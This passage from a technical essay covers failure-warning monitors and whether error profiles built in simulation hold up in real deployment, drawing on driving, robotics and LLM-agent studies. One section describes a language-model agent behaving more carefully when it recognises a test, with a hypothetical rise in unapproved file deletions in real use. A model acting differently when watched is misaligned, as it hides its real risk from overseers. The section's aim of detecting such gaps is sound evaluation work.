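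These are correlations, and the model's errors may partly cause the alarms. Some detectors track the model's own mistakes, so a model that is doing badly may set off more alarms. On SEA, a perfect detector that reset the model once, at the right moment, did about as well as no detector. The extra error therefore probably came from repeated or badly timed resets, or from streams that were harder to begin with.

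Retraining also costs money. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) compared retraining schedules on Australian electricity prices, measuring the cost of retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. At a relative cost of 0.9, the best schedule in hindsight included no retraining. At 0.1, the best schedule averaged 5.6 retrainings. ADWIN, a common drift detector, triggered one retraining on average in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost. Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts the accuracy of the old and new models and retrains when the expected saving is large enough. Its total cost was lower than ADWIN's in both cases.

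### Setting the threshold from the costs

An intervention is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its own cost:

p × s × F > C

The alarm should sound when p is above C/(sF), where p is the chance of failure at the current reading, s is the chance that the intervention prevents the failure, F is the cost of a failure and C is the cost of the intervention.

Suppose stopping a delivery robot costs $2, a failure costs $100, and a stop prevents half of all failures. The break-even point is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%, so alarms that are right only 8.6% of the time are worth acting on. If a failure costs $30, the break-even point is 13%, and the same alarms cost more than they save. Even if the average alarm meets the break-even point, every reading that sets off the alarm should meet it too. If the weakest of these readings lead to failure only 1% of the time, the threshold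 is too low in both cases.

A simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) tested a monitor that switches to a backup system when it raises an alarm. Halfway through 2,000 tasks, the main system's failure rate rose from 2% to either 8% or 20%. The backup failed 1% of the time but cost extra to use. After the rise to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 tasks on average, and switching reduced total failures from 220 to 41. After the rise to 8%, it raised an alarm in only 45% of runs, after 490 tasks on average, and total failures fell from 100 to 84.

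In the second case, switching reduced the failure rate from 8% to 1%, so each task switched to the backup prevented 0.07 failures on average. If the backup's extra cost per task was more than 0.07 times the cost of a failure, the monitor increased the total loss even though it reduced failures.

False alarms can also make the correct ones less useful. Singh notes that engineers who get too many alarms begin to ignore them or turn them off. If they ignore half the alarms, s is halved and the break-even point doubles. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore recommends setting the threshold by the number of alarms a team can handle. A team that can check 20 alarms a day from 10,000 runs needs a false alarm rate below 0.2%, whatever the resulting recall.

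A threshold may also need updating as conditions change. In simulated robot tasks, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared updating it after every attempt with updating it only after successful ones. Updating after every attempt cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures, probably because the high scores of failed attempts pushed the threshold up. When the threshold was updated only after successful attempts, the monitor caught 94% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. But under a harsher combination of changes, in which failures became much more common, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

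## Does a profile built in simulation hold in the real world?

An error profile made in simulation is useful after deployment only if three things carry over:

- **The failures.** The real system has to fail under roughly the same conditions as the simulated one, and about as often.
- **The readings.** A warning signal has to take similar values in both places when the conditions are alike.
- **The relation between them.** Readings that came before failures in simulation have to come before failures in the real world too.

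In an invented example, a simulated car's uncertainty averages 0.01 on good laps and 0.03 before a crash, so its engineers set the alarm at 0.02.

| | Good laps | Before a crash | Alarm at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 0.01 | 0.03 | Works |
| Real car with a noisy camera | 0.025 | 0.05 | Sounds on every lap |
| Real car with worn tyres | 0.01 | 0.01 | Never sounds |

With the noisy camera, uncertainty still rises before a crash, so moving the threshold to about 0.035 would fix the alarm. With the worn tyres, the car crashes because it slides. The camera images don't show the slide in advance, so no threshold would work, even if the simulator's images were perfectly realistic.

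A change in how often the system fails also matters, even if the signal works as well as before. *UniBYD* (2025), which trains robot hands in simulation, reports success rates above 95% in simulation and 62% on the real robot. When failures are more common, a larger share of alarms are right, so an operator who relied on the precision measured in simulation would trust the real robot's alarms too little.

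### A small car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made an early comparison of failures and signals in simulation and the real world. They used Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They copied the track into the car's simulator from a photograph and matched the camera and steering.

They tested DAVE-2 and two other networks that steer from camera images, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each network twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones, so some of the differences between the two versions may come from the training.

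Each of the six models then drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the real track, but the car's position on the road differed for all three networks, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. The real car can't report its position, so the researchers estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator seem more faithful than it was.

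Uncertainty, measured by the variance under Monte Carlo dropout, was significantly higher on the real car than in the simulator. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. For Epoch, a threshold set in the simulator would probably have caused many false alarms on the real track, even though every lap was successful.

To cause failures, Stocco and colleagues distorted the camera images in 19 ways, at five strengths each. Testing three networks at every distortion and strength gave 285 laps in each setting. The table shows how often the car left the road, calculated from their counts.

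| Distortion | Simulator | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, such as fog or snow | 93% | 88% |
| Noise | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 72% | 83% |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 60% | 84% |
| Lower image quality | 33% | 22% |
| All | 69% | 72% |

The overall failure rates are close, but the profile is quite wrong about brightness and contrast. The real failures were also worse. The car left the road and could not return in 191 real laps, compared with 152 simulated ones. When the researchers scored the severity of each result, the simulator and the real car matched in only 58% of cases. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated one in 15%.

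*ROBOGATE* (2026), a paper on testing robots in simulation, cites earlier work suggesting that the causes of failure carry over well to the real world even when the numerical thresholds differ. The small car's results partly fit this. Weather was the most harmful distortion in both settings and lower image quality the least harmful, but brightness and contrast moved from fourth place to second.

Simulation can also exaggerate a danger. The researchers computed patterns to push the steering to one side and added them to the images. These attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 real ones. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and in none of the real ones, possibly because natural noise in the real images weakened the patterns.

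The most encouraging result is that high uncertainty in simulation picked out most of the dangerous conditions that the simulated outcomes had missed. The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. Simulated uncertainty was above the median in 21 of those 25 tests, and in 21 of the 61 that the real car also passed. The paper puts the missed failures at 5%, which is four of all 86 tests, but those four are 16% of the 25 real failures.

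Two thirds of the failures caught this way came from DAVE-2, so there is less evidence for the other networks. The test also shows that uncertainty measured in simulation can identify risky conditions, but not that a reading taken on the moving car would give a warning in time.

### Later tests on real machines

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used the same trained system in every setting, which removes one weakness of the earlier study. They tested a version of DAVE-2 trained only on real images, and a second system that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried two mixtures of real and simulated driving. In one, a real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the researchers added virtual objects to the real sensor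 data.

The table shows failed runs for the three cases in which any setting produced a failure.

| System and course | Real car | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

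The simulator showed some failures that the real car didn't have and missed others that it did. Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the missed failures of the depth-sensor system to errors in sensing. When they gave the system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated sensor was too clean to reproduce these errors, so a profile from this simulator would contain no examples of them and no readings to go with them.

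The study used few runs and one small car, but a difference between none out of five and five out of five is unlikely to be chance. It did not test warning signals.

A signal from simulation sometimes needs only rescaling to work in the real world. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a vehicle that reached 12.8 metres per second in simulation with a real one that reached 5.6. It found that measurements of the path's shape carried over directly, but measurements of rate carried over only after a correction for speed. A vehicle's turning rate is its speed divided by the radius of the curve, so on a curve with a radius of 4 metres, the turning rate is 3.2 radians per second in simulation and 1.4 in reality. An alarm set at 2 radians per second would never sound on the real vehicle. Dividing the turning rate by the speed gives 0.25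 per metre in both cases.

Differences in timing can cause the same problem. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) trained networks in simulation to predict when a robot would fail to fit a wrench onto a nut. One network, which used the whole attempt so far, worked on the real robot and helped it succeed in fewer steps than a simple time limit did. Another, which used a window with a fixed number of steps, did not transfer directly because the real controller ran at a different frequency, so the same movement took half as many steps as in simulation.

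*I-FailSense* (2025) had less success with a failure detector trained entirely on simulated runs. On recordings of real robots, its precision rose but its recall dropped significantly, so it missed many more failures. The paper suggests this may be because the real scenes had more distracting objects and less stable camera views. For a safety monitor, missing failures is worse than raising false alarms, because the lack of an alarm suggests that nothing is wrong.

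### Conditions missing from the profile

A profile can also be accurate for every condition the engineers simulated and still be wrong about a new one. Garg and colleagues tested this with Living-17, a set of photographs of living things in 17 broad classes. They started with difference of confidence, which estimates accuracy from the drop in mean confidence, and fitted a regression to labelled examples of known shifts, such as damaged images of familiar kinds of animal. They then applied the regression to kinds of animal missing from the training data.

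The regression reduced the average error from 24.41 percentage points to 13.26, so learning from the known shifts helped. But ATC, which needs no examples of shifts, had an error of only 10.22 points.

The regression fell short because the relation between confidence and accuracy was different for the new animals. Suppose blur lowers mean confidence by 5 points and accuracy by 10. The regression learns to predict the loss of accuracy by doubling the drop in confidence. If unfamiliar animals also lower confidence by 5 points but accuracy by 25, the regression predicts a loss of 10 points and is off by 15. AutoEval's straight line had a similar problem with real photographs and was off by up to 14 points.

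The comparison shows that choosing a good signal can matter more than fitting on the wrong shifts. That doesn't mean fitting is harmful, because ATC starts from a better signal and might also have improved with a fit.

Even a rare missing condition can cause a large share of failures. Suppose a delivery robot's profile predicts a failure rate of 2%, but nobody thought to simulate wet leaves. If 3% of real trips involve wet leaves and half of those trips fail, the overall failure rate is

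0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 50% = 3.4%

and wet leaves cause 44% of all failures. More simulated runs would not reveal the mistake, because they would all leave out the same condition. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, make the same point about repeated successes in a test campaign.

A trial with real trips can quickly reveal common conditions that the simulation left out. If wet leaves occur on 3% of trips, 100 independent trips have a 95% chance of including at least one with wet leaves. For a condition that occurs once in 10,000 trips, reaching the same chance would take about 30,000 trips, and the operator would still have to recognise the condition as new.

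### Simulated customers and recognisable tests

When the agent is a language model, the simulation often includes another language model that plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulated users with 451 real people. The people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and talked to the same agent.

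The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave most of their information at the start, showed little real frustration, and changed their approach instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier and raised the agent's success rate above its rate with people.

Outcomes differed less than behaviour did. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. In their main results, the average gap between simulated and real customers ranged from about 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Separate groups of people differed by about 8 points, so the best simulated customers came close on this measure.

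*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Using a different model to play the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so the same profile may be less reliable for some groups of customers than for others.

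These differences could also affect warning signals. TRACER, for example, raises its risk score when a customer's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message, and its tests used simulated customers. Real people may change the subject or complain in conversations that end well, so a threshold set using simulated conversations could cause false alarms.

A language model might also behave differently because it can tell a test from real use. It might recognise a test from simulated customers who all write in the same style and make unusually complete requests, or from invented names or file systems with nothing personal in them. Training could have linked careful behaviour with text that looks like a test, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

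Suppose an agent checks with the user before deleting files in 99% of simulated tasks but 90% of real ones, and states 95% confidence in both. A profile built from the simulated tasks would put the rate of unapproved deletions at 1% when the real rate is 10%, and the agent's stated confidence would not reveal the difference. Adding more tests of the same style would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

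Engineers can look for such cues by training a classifier to tell simulated conversations from real ones. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the agent may be able to tell them apart too. Accuracy near 50% would be reassuring, but it would not prove that the agent can't tell them apart, because the agent might use cues that the classifier missed. Engineers can check more directly by comparing the agent's behaviour in a random sample of real runs with its behaviour in similar tests.

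### More realistic simulation

One way to address these problems is to improve the simulator. The mixed-reality results are good evidence that this can help, since the failure counts matched the real car's in every case. But mixed reality requires a real car on a real track, so it loses much of the speed and safety that make simulation attractive.

It may also be possible to make the real system's inputs look more like the simulator's. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model in the CARLA simulator on a clean overhead map of the road. On a full-size Ford van, their software converts the camera image into the same kind of map and translates the model's decisions into commands suited to the van. After about 30 minutes of calibration, the van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and stopped at stop signs without training on real driving data.

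This impressive proof of concept shows that driving behaviour can carry over to the real world in three kinds of situation, but it does not establish that the warning signals carry over too. The conversion could even hide a warning sign. If it turns a blurred image into a tidy but wrong map, a monitor that checks only the map may detect nothing unusual.

A simulator can also be realistic in one respect and not in others. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said reflections, shadows and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. A simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but not for testing how it detects its surroundings. In the review of 235 studies, 179 tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured at least two of four things: the match in sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle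 dynamics and safety outcomes. Just three measured all four. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues argue that researchers should also report how often a system passes in simulation and fails in reality, and the reverse.

Another option is to simulate more kinds of change, which Pham and colleagues found improved their accuracy estimates. However, Garg and colleagues object that engineers need to know a good deal about a future shift to simulate it usefully. Variety helps most with combinations and strengths of known changes, and least with changes nobody thought of, such as wet leaves.

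### A few real labels

Recalibration keeps the simulated profile and corrects it with a small number of real results. The number needed depends on what has changed.

The car with the noisy camera needs only a new threshold. Its engineers can set one from successful real laps, as FIPER's developers did with ten successful runs of each physical task.

Successful laps would not reveal the problem with the alarm in the car with worn tyres, because its readings on good laps are already correct. Only real crashes would show that the alarm does not go off before them. If the alarm caught 90% of crashes in simulation but misses the first three real ones, the engineers should already doubt it, since the chance of three misses in a row would be 1 in 1,000 if the 90% rate still held.

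A few real tests can also correct the simulated failure rate. Suppose engineers run 50 tests both in simulation and on the real robot. The robot fails 40% of them and its simulated copy 30%. Over 5,000 simulated tests, the copy fails 24%, so the 50 tests were harder than usual. A corrected estimate is

40 + (24 − 30) = 34%

This is a simple use of control variates, a statistical technique that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues mention as one way to use an imperfect simulator. It makes the estimate more precise only if the tests that fail in simulation also tend to fail in reality. If the results are unrelated, the correction adds noise, and the engineers would do better to use the 40%.

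### Reproducing a shift after it appears

Engineers don't have to foresee every shift if they can reproduce it after it happens. Leest and colleagues call their version of this idea online model testing. It applies to models that use tabular data and distinguishes faults in the data pipeline from changes in the customers.

Suppose a streaming service's records show that 60% of customers' ages went missing this week and that the system replaced them with 33. The engineers take old records with known outcomes and:

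1. replace the age with 33 in a random 60% of them
2. give more weight to the records that resemble this week's customers, judging only by values that the fault did not affect
3. run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known outcomes.

Running the test again with the correct ages shows how much the model would gain if the engineers repaired the fault.

Leest and colleagues added faults to real records from a music-streaming service whose customers were also changing over time. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

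| Fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Reproduce both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Outdated values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Changed calculations | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |

Reproducing both changes gave the smallest error for all three faults. It also did best on a set of 12 public datasets, where its error with missing values was 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change. But for a model that predicts loan defaults, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1 when values were missing.

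In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the engineers had identified every fault correctly, which is optimistic. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates got worse but were still useful.

The tests can also show which repair matters most. In a 12-week illustration, a failed database join affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. An engineer who ranked the faults by the size of the shift could have repaired the wrong one first.

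In week 8 of the same illustration, the estimate missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and performance would have fallen even without the added faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. If customers with the same records had become more likely to leave, the old outcomes would have been wrong for the new customers. The theorem on identifying accuracy rules out a general solution to that problem without labels, which here took 37 days to arrive.
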